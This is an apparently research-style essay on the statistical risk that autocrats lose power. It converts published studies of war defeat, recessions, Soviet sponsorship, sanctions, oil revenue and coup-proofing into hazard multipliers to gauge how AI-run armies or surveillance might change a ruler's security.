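Losing a war multiplies a leader's hazard of irregular removal by 8.1 at the peak, but by only 2.3 on average over ten years. If the baseline hazard is 4% a year and other ways of losing office are ignored, a leader who loses a war at the start of a decade has about a 60% chance of irregular removal by the end of it, compared with 33% for a leader at peace. A permanent multiplier of 8.1 would give 96%. A forecaster who expects AI to change the hazard permanently should therefore compare her multiplier with the ten-year average as well as the peak. Goemans assumed in advance how the effect would fade, so the exact numbers for later years depend on that assumption.

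Leaders who start a war have a lower hazard of irregular removal (coefficient −1.053), possibly because the officers most likely to plot against them are away at the front. If they lose the war within the year, adding the coefficient for defeat (2.096) gives 1.043, a hazard multiplier of 2.8. For a leader who loses after another state attacks, the coefficients for defeat and for being attacked (0.222) give a multiplier of 10. In Goemans's simulations, a leader of a mixed regime who had come to power irregularly faced a 15% risk of irregular removal within a year at peace, and a 37% risk after starting and losing a war.

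Some of these removals were not coups. Foreign forces directly overthrew 43 of the leaders in Goemans's data, only about 9% of all irregular removals, but the share must be much higher among leaders who had just lost a war. If, to take an invented figure, foreign armies carried out a third of the removals after defeat and almost none of the rest, the multipliers for removal by domestic forces would be about 5 and 12 rather than 8 and 18. Goemans tried to model foreign and domestic removals separately, which his method allows only if the two are independent. One of his two statistical tests suggested they were not, so he kept them together.

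Wars don't happen to rulers at random, and this can bias the estimates in either direction. Leaders who would fall if they lost have reason to avoid risky wars. If they do, the defeats on record involve unusually secure leaders, and the estimated multiplier is too low. But leaders who already fear a coup may start a war to keep the army busy. In 1978 Idi Amin was purging his inner circle in Uganda, and supporters of his vice-president revolted in two army regiments. Amin's troops pursued the survivors into Tanzania, which began the war that ended his rule. In a regression, this counts as a defeat followed by a removal, even though the threat to Amin came before both, so cases like this make the estimated multiplier too high.

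The average for autocracies also hides large differences. *War outcomes and leader tenure* (Croco and Weeks, 2016) argues that a war's outcome should matter most for leaders who were responsible for entering it and whose country has institutions that can remove them. Autocracies vary greatly in whether they have such institutions. *An End to the War Doesn't Mean the End of Putin* (MacKinnon, 2023) reports Croco and Weeks's finding that since 1919 the leaders of highly personalized dictatorships have largely survived their wars, however badly the wars went. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who studied authoritarian regimes at the CIA, told MacKinnon that war can even protect such a leader from a coup by the elite, whose members come to believe that they will survive or fall together.

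If the multiplier is close to 1 for highly personalist dictators, it must be above the average of 39 for other autocrats. A ruler who controls a machine army might also have a low multiplier, since nobody around him would have the means to punish failure. For such a ruler, AI could reduce the effect of other shocks as well as change the baseline hazard.

### Recessions and political crises

The evidence on economic collapse mostly concerns coup attempts rather than the removal of leaders. Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 earlier studies and found that researchers had used very different explanatory factors, which leaves them free to choose ones that support their own theory. To find out which results depend on such choices, Gassebner's team ran an extreme bounds analysis, which estimates the same effect repeatedly with different control variables.

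They put seven common variables in every regression, including income, growth, democracy and the time since the last coup. They then tested 59 other variables, combining each with every possible set of up to three of the rest, which gave roughly 32,000 regressions per variable. They call a variable robust if more than 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lies on one side of zero. When they compared countries within the same region, only eight of the 59 were robust. Among the common variables, slow growth and previous coups were robust, while income and democracy were not.

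Because these are linear models, each coefficient is a change in the monthly probability of a coup attempt. To turn it into a multiplier, one adds the change to the baseline probability r and divides by r:

M = 1 + (coefficient × change in the factor) / r

The coefficient for growth is −0.0148, which only makes sense if growth is measured as a fraction, so that a fall of ten percentage points is a change of −0.10. If growth were measured in percent, the same fall would add almost 15 percentage points to the monthly risk of a coup. With growth as a fraction, the fall adds 0.00148, or about 0.15 percentage points.

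The choice of r matters more. The long-run average of roughly 4 attempts per 100 country-years is about 0.34% a month. The rate in this sample should be somewhat higher, because the sample ends in 2011 and excludes the quieter years that followed. Gassebner and colleagues count 465 coups since 1950. If all 164 countries had been independent throughout, that would be 0.38% of country-months. Many were still colonies in the 1950s, so the true figure is probably a little above 0.4%. But their average regression used only about 48,000 country-months, because data on other factors were missing, and they do not report how many coups those months contain. The rate would be at most 0.97%, if all 465 coups fell within those months.

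| Factor | Added monthly risk | Multiplier at r = 0.34% | At 0.4% | At 0.97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth lower by ten points | 0.15 points | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| One more government crisis | 0.57 points | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more purge | 0.45 points | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| One more general strike | 0.14 points | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With the average standard errors and r = 0.34%, the 95% intervals for the multipliers are roughly 1.0 to 1.9 for growth and 1.9 to 3.5 for a government crisis. These multipliers describe a typical country in the sample. For a very stable democracy with a coup risk of 0.1% a year, the same 0.57 points would imply a multiplier of about 69, but that figure comes from the form of the model, not from evidence about stable democracies.

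Goemans's paper provides a check on the growth result because it uses a different model and a different outcome. Its coefficient on growth for irregular removal is −2.775, so a ten-point fall in growth gives a multiplier of exp(0.2775), or 1.3, with an interval of 1.2 to 1.5. A 20-point fall, far worse than an ordinary recession, gives 1.7. On his estimates, growth would have to fall by about 76 percentage points to endanger a leader as much as the first year after a lost war.

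The multiplier of 2.7 for a government crisis is harder to interpret. In the underlying data, a government crisis is a rapidly developing situation that threatens to bring down the regime, which is close to a description of coup danger itself. Crises are also counted by year, so a crisis that a coup sets off in March can appear as a predictor of that same coup. The figure is useful for forecasting, but it probably exaggerates the effect of a crisis on the risk of a coup.

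Previous coups present a similar problem. In comparisons within regions, a past coup adds 1.32 percentage points to the monthly risk, a multiplier of 4.9 at r = 0.34%, before accounting for the decline in risk over time. When Gassebner and colleagues compared each country only with itself at other times, the effect disappeared. One reason is that the variable hardly changes within a country, because it can't change back after the first coup. But lasting differences between countries could also produce the larger estimate, if the same weaknesses lead to both the first coup and later ones.

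### Armies and coup-proofing

The factors most relevant to the argument about AI describe the military, and none of them proved robust. The number of separate military organizations, the usual measure of coup-proofing, had an average effect of almost exactly zero. Its multiplier at r = 0.34% is 1.0 for each additional organization, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.4, and the effect was statistically significant in only 1% of the regressions that compared countries within regions. Military spending, growth in military spending, and having an officer as head of government were not robust either.

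Army size is the closest measure of how many people a ruler relies on for force. The average coefficient is −0.0003 for each unit of the natural logarithm of military personnel. An army one-tenth the size is 2.3 units lower on that scale, which gives a multiplier of about 1.2, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.6. This estimate doesn't support the idea that the number of soldiers alone has a large effect on coup attempts. But we can't use it to predict what would happen if machines replaced nine in ten soldiers, because small armies usually belong to small or peaceful states, and their soldiers still do all the fighting.

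Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing their test does not prove a factor irrelevant. Other researchers disagree with them about the military. In a 2012 study, Jonathan Powell argued that its characteristics matter more than economic conditions, and he found fewer coup attempts in states with larger armies. Coup-proofing may also look useless here because, as Baker and his coauthors suggested, endangered rulers are the ones who adopt it. If it halves the risk for rulers who started with twice the normal risk, they will look no safer than anyone else.

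### Whether recessions cause coups

The link between growth and coups could also run in the opposite direction. When people expect a coup, investors hold back, businesses postpone purchases and those who can move their money abroad do so, which lowers growth before any coup takes place. Goemans cites four studies from the 1990s that found lower growth where people anticipated an irregular change of leader. Using the previous year's growth, as Gassebner and colleagues do, rules out the damage that a coup itself does to the economy, but not the damage from expecting one.

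Another of their results shows that a robust correlation can reveal little about causes. Faster population growth went with fewer coups, at a multiplier of about 0.83 for each extra percentage point. They had not expected this and could not explain it, and the only earlier study to test population growth had predicted the opposite.

To separate cause from effect, researchers look for something that changes growth but has no other connection with coups, such as the weather in a farming economy. They use it to predict growth, then test whether the predicted growth is related to coups. Fear of a coup cannot cause a drought, so reverse causation cannot explain the relationship. Nam Kyu Kim used this two-stage method in a 2016 study of 148 countries from 1960 to 2005, comparing each country with itself over time. He found that lower growth increased the risk of a coup attempt, a result significant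 at the 1% level. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone had used rainfall in a similar way in 2011, and found that droughts in sub-Saharan Africa tended to be followed by moves toward democracy. Recessions therefore appear to contribute to both coups and regime change. The method fails if the weather affects these outcomes other than through growth, for instance if a drought drives hungry people into the capital.

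In *Political Fragility* (2024), Aliona Cebotari and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used machine learning to look for combinations of conditions that precede coups. They found that low growth, high inflation, political instability and conflict amplify one another, and have the largest effect in poor and badly governed countries. In such a model, no factor has a single multiplier, because its effect depends on the other conditions.

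Chiozza and Goemans's data show no clear sign that military defeat multiplies the risk of forcible removal by more in a recession. The estimated multiplier was about 16 in both growing and shrinking economies. It was 13 during civil wars and 25 at other times, a difference well within the margin of error. A constant multiplier can still produce large jumps in absolute risk when crises coincide. If a recession raises a hazard from 4% to 6%, a defeat that multiplies it by 8 adds 42 percentage points instead of 28.

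Published multipliers also tend to be too large, because journals and researchers favor statistically significant results. Suppose a factor truly multiplies the hazard by 1.65, so that b is 0.5, and that studies of a typical size have a standard error of 0.5. An estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 0.98, nearly twice the true value. About one study in six will exceed that by chance, and the average b among those studies will be about 1.25. A reader who sees only the significant studies would therefore think the factor multiplies the hazard by about 3.5 instead of 1.65.

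Of the 21 earlier studies of growth that Gassebner and colleagues list, eight found a consistently significant effect and thirteen did not, so null results on this question do get published. Their own figures average over both significant and insignificant regressions, which removes one source of exaggeration. But the figures also show how easily a researcher could find a significant result by choosing the right controls. Guerrilla warfare, for example, failed their robustness test but was significant in 53% of the regressions that compared countries within regions.

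The coefficient for defeat in war is six times its standard error in Goemans's paper and nine times in the 2011 book, so selective publication is very unlikely to have created the effect, though the multiplier still varies between 8 and 18 depending on the choice of controls. The coefficients for growth in the extreme bounds analysis and for defeated presidents in democracies are each only about twice their standard errors. If the true effects are modest, estimates that barely reach statistical significance are the most likely to be exaggerated.

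## Foreign backing as a benchmark

Defeat and recession endanger rulers, whereas foreign patrons try to protect them, partly by reducing what they need from their own people. A dictator whose patron pays for the army can tax less, and one whose patron trains the secret police can rely less on his generals. AI could give a ruler similar advantages. The record of foreign-backed dictatorships therefore helps in estimating how far below one a hazard multiplier could fall, and how much danger a ruler faces if an outside supplier withdraws.

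### Client regimes since 1946

Adam Casey's *The Durability of Client Regimes* measures this protection across 280 autocracies between 1946 and 2010, 90 of them clients of the United States, the Soviet Union, France or Britain. Its list of regimes comes from *Autocratic Breakdown* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014), which counts a regime as over when elected leaders or a different autocratic group replace the group in power.

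Casey's Cox models give these multipliers for regime failure:

| Factor | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Any foreign sponsor | about 0.6 |
| Soviet sponsor | 0.17 to 0.23, depending on the model |
| American, French or British sponsor | no clear effect |
| Civil war | 2.4 |
| Regime that began in a coup | 1.9 |
| Party that supports the ruler | 0.63 |

The Soviet estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.44 in the first model, but even the upper end means the hazard fell by more than half. *Ties to the Rest* (Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz, 2017), which uses the same list of regimes, counted 206 breakdowns in 3,912 years of autocratic rule. That is 5.3% a year, or a 41% chance of breakdown within ten years. A multiplier of 0.2 would reduce the annual hazard to about 1.1% and the ten-year chance to 10%.

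The average multiplier for all sponsors doesn't fit either the Soviet clients or the Western ones. If Western backing had no effect (a multiplier of 1) and Soviet backing had a multiplier of 0.2, Soviet clients would need to supply about half of all the years of client rule to produce an average of 0.6. Only 19 of the 90 regimes had Soviet backing, but they lasted much longer than the others and so contributed more years.

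Domestic factors could offset some of the protection from foreign backing. Assuming proportional hazards, a Soviet client in a civil war had about half the hazard of an unbacked regime at peace (0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48). If Moscow also helped a client build its ruling party, a model that controls for parties leaves out the protection that came through the party. With the multiplier of 0.63 for a supporting party included, such a regime would have a combined multiplier of about 0.13 (0.2 × 0.63).

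### Commissars inside the army

Casey attributes the difference to what each patron did with its clients' armies. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, he said both superpowers modeled those armies on their own. The Americans wanted a professional force that stayed out of politics and ran its own affairs. In a fragile dictatorship, such a force became a well-armed rival to the ruler.

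Soviet advisers placed political commissars and security officers inside their clients' armed forces. Commissars are party officials who work alongside commanders and report to the party. An officer planning a coup has to approach other officers, and under this system any conversation might reach the party without passing through the officer's superiors. This made plots harder to organize, even though the army still consisted of people who could refuse orders, and no Soviet client lost power to a military coup.

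South Vietnam had the opposite experience. American advisers began building its army in the 1950s. President Ngo Dinh Diem feared that army, so he gave top commands to political allies and set up a paramilitary force and several overlapping intelligence agencies. The advisers thought this was irrational. In November 1960 American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him, but the paramilitary civil guard held them off until loyal troops arrived. Diem then purged the officer corps further, which increased its resentment. Three years later the army deposed him with American support, and about half a dozen more regime changes followed within a couple of years.

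A ruler who used AI to monitor his officers' messages and movements would automate the commissar's job without replacing any soldiers. Casey's result makes it plausible that this would greatly reduce the hazard of officers' coups. It is weaker evidence about an army of machines, where stolen credentials could give someone control of the whole force, a risk that commissars did not create. The Soviet method also did little for fighting strength. Casey said that the Soviets could not make the Afghan army as capable as they wanted, and that Ethiopia was similar.

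Preventing coups probably does not explain the whole Soviet effect. If coups caused half of all breakdowns among other autocracies, eliminating them would give a multiplier of 0.5. Reaching 0.2 would also require a 60% fall in the hazard from uprisings, elections, rebellions and invasions. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968, which local soldiers might have refused to do. Attributing the full reduction to the commissars would therefore overstate their effect, because the Red Army contributed part of it.

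### Estimating a rate from zero coups

Because no Soviet client fell to a coup, the usual Cox method cannot produce a meaningful multiplier for coups. Suppose ten regimes are standing, two of them Soviet clients, and a coup topples one of the other eight. If the multiplier for Soviet backing is M, the probability that the coup topples one of those eight rather than a client is 8 / (8 + 2M). This is 80% when M is 1, 98% when M is 0.1 and 100% when M is 0. Every coup in the data is more probable under a smaller M, so the estimate shrinks toward zero. The same problem arose with the victorious leaders in Chiozza and Goemans's study.

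The true multiplier could be above zero even though the estimate is zero. Suppose the 19 regimes averaged 25 years under Soviet sponsorship, or 475 years in all, and that coups ended 2% of other autocracies each year. Both figures are assumptions. Without protection, the expected number of coups would be 9.5. Zero coups in 475 years gives an upper limit of about 3/475, or 0.63% a year, so the multiplier could be as high as 0.32. If coups ended only 1% of other autocracies each year, the limit would be 0.63. A common correction for groups with no events adds half an event, which gives a multiplier of 0.05 in the 2% case.

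Even these limits are probably too tight, because they treat each year as a separate test. Twenty-five years without a coup in one country may reflect a single lasting feature of that country. If each regime counts as one test, zero coups in 19 regimes is compatible with up to 15% of such regimes eventually falling to a coup.

The system also did not deter every plotter. Ethiopian generals failed to overthrow Mengistu Haile Mariam in May 1989, and the Afghan defense minister, Shahnawaz Tanai, failed to overthrow President Najibullah in March 1990. The multiplier for successful coups can therefore be near zero while the multiplier for attempts is much higher.

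### How patrons chose their clients

Patrons did not choose their clients at random. According to Casey, the United States had no interest in supporting Field Marshal Phibun after his 1947 coup in Thailand until the communist victory in China and the invasion of South Korea made the region seem more dangerous. If Washington tended to help governments under threat, its clients started with a higher hazard than other autocracies. Its support could then appear to have no effect even if it lowered the hazard, as with coup-proofing.

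For Soviet clients, the bias may run the other way. Moscow often backed disciplined revolutionary parties that had already won a war or built a strong organization. If such regimes would have had half the normal hazard without help, an observed multiplier of 0.2 implies a true multiplier of 0.4 for the backing itself. Heurlin's *Replication Data for: Authoritarian Aid and Regime Durability* examines whether the effect of Soviet aid depended on how well the recipient's institutions matched the donor's. If it did, the same aid would have done less for a monarchy or a military junta than for a communist party.

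Casey's comparison of patrons shows that having a powerful foreign patron is not enough to make a regime durable, but it cannot separate the effects of Soviet methods from those of the kinds of regime that accepted them. A better test would compare these regimes with similar ones that received Soviet money but refused the commissars.

### Losing a backer

If Soviet sponsorship multiplied the hazard by 0.17 to 0.23, losing it might multiply the hazard by the inverse, about 4 to 6. Inverting the interval from Casey's first model gives 2.3 to 14. These multipliers apply to the low hazard of a protected regime. A multiplier of 5 would raise that hazard from about 1% a year to about 5%, which is normal for an autocracy. Applying the same multiplier to an average regime would give 27% a year, which Casey's results do not support.

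The inversion is also valid only if withdrawal undoes everything sponsorship did. Commissars and security services could stay in place after the Soviet advisers went home. If withdrawal removes only half of the protection, measured on the Cox model's logarithmic scale, the multiplier is 1/√0.2, or 2.2. A ruler who rents a machine army from a foreign company might keep much less protection, since the company could stop updates or shut the systems down.

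The end of Soviet support provides a direct, if crude, test. Consider 14 regimes that relied on Moscow at the start of 1989:

| Location | Fallen by the end of 1992 | Still in power |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland | None |
| Elsewhere | Afghanistan, Ethiopia | Angola, Cuba, Laos, Mongolia, Mozambique, North Korea, Vietnam |

Seven of 14 regimes fell in four years, which corresponds to a hazard of 17% a year, about 16 times the 1.1% estimated for Soviet clients. But the European regimes fell within months of one another. Each collapse encouraged protesters in the next country, and Moscow had made clear that it would not send troops. Outside Europe, two of nine regimes fell, a hazard of about 6% a year and a multiplier of about 6. Mongolia's communists held and won a free election in 1990. If that counts as a breakdown, the hazard outside Europe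 is 10% a year and the multiplier is nearly 10.

The non-European figures are close to the inverted ratio, but they are based on only two or three events, and another analyst might add Syria or South Yemen to the list. The results also depend on the dates chosen, because a regime that fell in late 1989 could count as a failure either during Soviet sponsorship or after it ended. Counting such cases as failures after sponsorship ended makes sponsorship look more protective and its withdrawal more dangerous.

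Soviet funds and weapons helped Najibullah hold on in Afghanistan for three more years after Soviet troops left in February 1989. He fell in April 1992, a few months after the aid stopped, when a militia commander whose men he had been paying joined his enemies. Rebels defeated both his regime and Mengistu's, and neither ended in a coup by the regular army.

Some Western clients also collapsed after their patrons left, although Western backing had no clear effect on average. South Vietnam fell in 1975, two years after American troops withdrew, and the Afghan army collapsed in 2021. Both governments were fighting strong insurgencies that foreign forces had helped hold back. Foreign backing can be essential to a government in that position even if it makes little difference to the typical client.

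### Sanctions

Sanctions provide many more cases to study than the loss of a patron, though they impose a different kind of pressure. They reduce the money a ruler can use to pay soldiers and reward supporters. But they can also rally people around him, and domestic producers who replace banned imports may profit from them. *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries*, a review of the research, reports that sanctions tend to increase both protest and government repression. A ruler who could automate repression might therefore survive sanctions more easily.

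Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, found evidence from many countries that economic pressure destabilizes the leaders it targets. Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010), in *Dealing with tyranny*, found that the effect depends on the type of autocracy. Sanctions made both regular and irregular changes of ruler more likely in personalist regimes, where one individual holds power, but had little effect in single-party and military regimes. Personalist rulers often depend on a narrow group of supporters and on revenue from abroad, so a cut in that revenue quickly affects the people who keep them in power.

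This complicates the finding that personalist dictators tend to survive military defeat. Such a ruler may be safe from elites who want to punish him for defeat but still vulnerable when he can no longer pay them. AI would reduce this vulnerability only if running the machines cost less, or depended less on foreign suppliers, than paying the people they replaced.

*Western Sanctions and Coups d'État* (Langer 2024) covers 156 countries from 1972 to 2013, with 183 coups in 5,219 country-years, or 3.5% a year. Western sanctions initially added about 4.2 percentage points to the annual risk of a coup, and the effect shrank by 0.7 points a year. Relative to the 3.5% average, the multiplier starts at 2.2, falls to 1.6 in the fourth year and reaches 1 in the seventh. If the effect then stays at zero, the multiplier averages 1.4 over ten years. The comparable multipliers for defeat in war were 8.1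 at the peak and 2.3 over a decade.

For the years after the Cold War, Langer estimates that sanctions added 1.7 points to the risk of any coup and 2.1 points to the risk of a successful one. The second figure can be larger, even though every successful coup is also a coup, because the estimates come from separate models and the model for successful coups drops failed attempts from the data. The difference is too small to show that sanctions raise the success rate. United Nations sanctions had no significant effect, but they coincided with a coup in only five observations, far too few to rule out an effect.

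Governments often impose sanctions in response to a coup, and countries that have had one coup are more likely to have another. Langer therefore uses the previous year's sanctions and controls for recent coups. But the models compare countries within the same region, so lasting differences between countries could still inflate the estimated effect of sanctions, as they could for the effect of past coups in Gassebner and colleagues' regressions.

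The sharpest challenge to the sanctions findings is *Hazards or Hassles* (Licht 2015), which argues that earlier studies overstated the effect because leaders who attract threats and sanctions may already differ in their risk of losing office. After accounting for these differences and using better data on how leaders fell, Licht found a much smaller effect and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilize their targets. Her study covers leaders' survival in general, so it does not directly contradict an increase in coups, but it is good reason to treat 2.2 as a high estimate for the first year of sanctions and to consider values close to 1.

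### Ties between autocracies

Rulers can also draw support from ordinary connections with other autocracies. Tansey and colleagues measured four kinds of connection for 250 autocratic regimes between 1949 and 2008. They estimated how a one-standard-deviation difference in each kind of connection changed the hazard of breakdown. The table converts their coefficients into multipliers.

| Connection with other autocracies | One standard deviation | Multiplier | 95% interval |
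|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 18.3% of GDP | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.41 |
| Migration | 8.9% of the population | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.97 |
| Diplomatic ties | 4.6 per million inhabitants | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Shorter total distance | 186,652 km | 0.83 | 0.68 to 1.01 |

Trade appears to have an even stronger effect than Soviet sponsorship, but 18.3% of GDP is a very large difference in trade. For trade worth 5% of GDP, the same coefficient gives a multiplier of 0.58. The inverse suggests that losing this much trade would multiply the hazard by 1.7.

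Trade is also the connection most likely to result from durability rather than cause it. A regime that has lasted 30 years has had time to sign agreements and build trade routes, and foreign companies may avoid one that seems about to fall. Tansey and colleagues acknowledge this problem for trade and diplomacy, and they tried measuring the connections several years earlier. They consider reverse causation less likely for migration, but migration has a much weaker effect, with a multiplier of 0.76 (1.3 when inverted).

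Trade with powerful autocracies did not bring extra safety. With total autocratic trade held constant, one standard deviation more trade with China and Russia was associated with a hazard multiplier of 1.6, although the interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5. Perhaps the two countries trade more with regimes already in trouble. Trade with democracies was also associated with a higher hazard, with a multiplier of 1.4.

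Ties to other autocracies can also determine how much Western pressure harms a ruler. The officers who seized power in Haiti in 1991 had few such ties. They faced UN-authorized sanctions and had no important partner to help them evade the pressure, which contributed to their departure. Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe had partners in the region and beyond who resisted calls for sanctions, and it outlasted years of Western pressure.

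## Earlier substitutes for popular and military cooperation

Soviet commissars watched a client state's officers but did not replace them, whereas other rulers have found substitutes for people whose cooperation they could not count on. They have relied on oil revenue instead of taxes, set up guard units to counterbalance the army, hired foreigners as police, and used cameras in place of informers. These cases are closer to AI replacing human cooperation than a lost war or a recession is, because the ruler needs some group less. But no ruler has replaced every group at once, and many have spent what they saved on one group to buy the loyalty of another.

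### Oil and other unearned income

A government that sells oil can tax less and has less to fear from strikes in other industries. It therefore depends less on taxpayers and many workers, but it still needs soldiers and oil workers. In late 1978 a strike by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the shah's export revenue, and he fled the country in January 1979.

Dictators with more oil tend to stay in office longer, as Crespo Cuaresma, Oberhofer and Raschky found in *Oil and the duration of dictatorships* (2011). They studied 106 dictators between 1980 and 2004. In a working paper with the same title, Crespo Cuaresma, Oberhofer and Raschky (2008) explain the link with a model in which a dictator shares the oil revenue equally with a group of kingmakers, the powerful supporters who could depose him. A coup needs all of them, succeeds with probability π, and makes one of them dictator at random.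 If it fails, they lose everything. With some rearranging, a kingmaker favors a coup if

π × (D − K) / m > (1 − π) × (a + K)

where m is the number of kingmakers, a is each one's current share of the oil revenue, K is the value of remaining a kingmaker in future, and D is the value of being dictator in future. Suppose there are ten kingmakers, π is 0.5, K is 10 and D is 150. The left side is then 7. If a is 2, the right side is 6 and the kingmakers revolt. If a is 5, it is 7.5 and they stay loyal.

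Needing fewer kingmakers barely helps the dictator in this model. If their number halves, each receives almost twice as much oil money but also has twice the chance of becoming the next dictator.

The prediction that oil protects dictators depends on the equal split. In the model, the dictator's extra reward is a fixed amount, so new oil makes loyalty more valuable without making his position more attractive. If he kept most of the oil, a new field would also increase the reward for overthrowing him. Nigeria, a major oil producer, had eight successful coups between 1960 and 1993.

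Causation could also run the other way, since a secure dictator can attract investors and pump more oil. In the preliminary draft *Resource Discoveries and Duration of Autocratic Leadership*, Brausmann and Grieg (2019) instead studied discoveries of giant oil and gas fields. A ruler can pay for more exploration but can't choose the year it succeeds. In data on more than 500 leaders, they found that discoveries lowered an autocrat's hazard of losing office. They also report that Andersen and Aslaksen (2013) found that oil was associated with longer tenure in authoritarian and intermediate regimes, but had no effect in democracies.

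Wright, Frantz and Geddes, in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), found that oil lowered the risk that a rival autocratic group would take over, but not the risk of democratization, after they controlled for lasting differences between countries. Oil income also raised military spending, so they suggest that oil may protect regimes by deterring coups. On this account, oil frees rulers from depending on taxpayers and lets them pay soldiers more, whereas AI might let them do without both taxpayers and soldiers.

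*Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012), a dissertation covering 151 states from 1962 to 2008, found a similar pattern for wealth in general. When Powell left military budgets out of his model, moving from the 80th to the 20th percentile of national income raised the annual chance of a coup attempt from 2.2% to 3.5%. When he added spending per soldier, income no longer had a clear effect. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of spending per soldier lowered the annual chance from 3.3% to 1.9%, a multiplier of 0.58. Over ten years, this would reduce the chance of at least one attempt from 29% to 17%.

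Researchers still dispute the political effects of oil. According to Brausmann and Grieg, Haber and Menaldo found no sign that oil harms democracy in data going back to 1800, but Andersen and Ross found that it has since about 1980, after governments took more direct control of their oil industries in the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil helps a ruler mainly when the state controls the revenue. Machines that a private company owns and operates might likewise give a ruler less independence than machines the state can run itself.

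Foreign aid and remittances, the money that migrants send home, can also replace tax revenue. Ahmed (2012), in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, studied 97 countries from 1975 to 2004 and found that both made government turnover and regime collapse less likely in more autocratic countries. To test for cause and effect, he used rises in the oil price, which increased aid and remittances from oil exporters to poor Muslim countries without oil. Remittances go to families rather than the government, but Ahmed argues that rulers respond by cutting welfare and spending the savings on their supporters. Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright (2018), in *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships*, found that remittances also help people protest, since families with money from abroad depend less on the regime.

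### Parallel armed forces

Many rulers counterbalance the army with presidential guards, militarized police or militias outside its chain of command. The ruler then depends less on the army for protection from a coup, and plotters need the cooperation of more organizations. This only partly replaces the army's cooperation, because the army still exists and members of the new forces could also refuse to cooperate.

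Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is Powell's main example. After seizing power in 1965, Mobutu set out to build a professional army, but in 1966 its commanders forced him to dismiss his prime minister. He then changed course and created a series of rival units, including a special presidential division and a civil guard. By 1980 Zaire ranked in the top tenth of countries for counterbalancing. Mobutu also more than doubled spending per soldier between 1966 and 1975, although much of the money went to graft rather than training. No coup removed him in more than 30 years. But his army became too weak to fight, and in 1997 rebels backed by Rwanda drove him from power.

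Powell estimated the effects on coup attempts and on their success in two linked stages, because observed attempts are not a random sample of the coups officers consider. The first three rows of the table compare countries at the 20th and 80th percentiles, and multipliers are in brackets.

| Increase in | Annual chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Armored vehicles per soldier | 31% lower (0.69) | No clear effect |
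| Paramilitary share of all troops | No clear effect | 31% lower (0.69) |
| Combined counterbalancing score | No clear effect | From 69% to 36% (0.52) |
| Number of ground forces | No clear effect | From 77% to 22% (0.29) |

If parallel forces leave the number of attempts unchanged, the multipliers in the last column also apply to the rate of successful coups. The combined score is the least reliable of these measures, because missing data removed 49 countries and over 71% of the observations.

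In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) also found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed but does not reduce the number of attempts. She combined new data on security forces with case studies of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. She found that parallel forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to fight back, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, can expect a new regime to disband their unit.

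A human guard has its own jobs to defend, so it still has a reason to resist a coup after plotters capture its commander. A machine force would resist on the ruler's command alone, so plotters who stole its access codes could end its resistance.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found nearly the reverse. In data from 1975 to 1999, dividing the military affected the risk of a coup attempt but had no robust effect on whether attempts succeeded. The risk of an attempt fell until a country had about two equally strong military organizations, then rose with further division.

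A common way to count forces of unequal size is to square each one's share of the total, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. Two equal forces count as 2, while an army with 90% of the strength and a guard with 10% count as 1.2. If machines grew from nothing to 90% of a country's military strength, the count would rise from 1 to 2 and then fall to 1.2. On Böhmelt and Pilster's curve, the risk of a coup attempt would fall and then rise. But their data cover organizations of people, any of which might rebel, so the curve may not hold for machines.

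In *Coup-proofing*, Jin (2024) responded to these conflicting findings by building a broader index from 16 indicators, such as secret police, purges of officers, and civilians in charge of the defense and interior ministries. Jin used the indicators to estimate each country's overall level of coup-proofing in each year, much as an exam uses easier and harder questions to estimate a student's ability. The index covers 76 countries from 1965 to 2005, with scores from about −1.8 to 1.9.

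A one-point rise in the index multiplied the odds of a coup attempt by 0.65 (interval 0.46 to 0.93) and the odds of a successful coup by 0.64 (interval 0.42 to 0.99). When annual risks are low, these odds ratios are close to hazard multipliers. Moving from the bottom of the index to the top would multiply the hazard of an attempt by about 0.2, but few rulers have changed their security forces and cabinets that much.

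Jin found that attempts and successful coups fell by the same proportion, which implies that coup-proofing deters plotters without making the remaining attempts more likely to fail. When Jin controlled for democracy and income, only the effect on attempts remained statistically significant. De Bruin found that parallel forces make attempts more likely to fail but do not deter them.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Powell treats generous military budgets as a way to prevent coups because they keep officers content, while Jin counts budget cuts as coup-proofing because they leave plotters with fewer resources. Military regimes also score lowest on Jin's index, so the index partly measures whether officers already run the country. Powell's own findings vary too. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which uses data ending in 2000, he concluded that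 parallel forces deter coup activity, but in his dissertation he found no clear effect on attempts. Gassebner and colleagues also found no robust link between coup-proofing and coup attempts.

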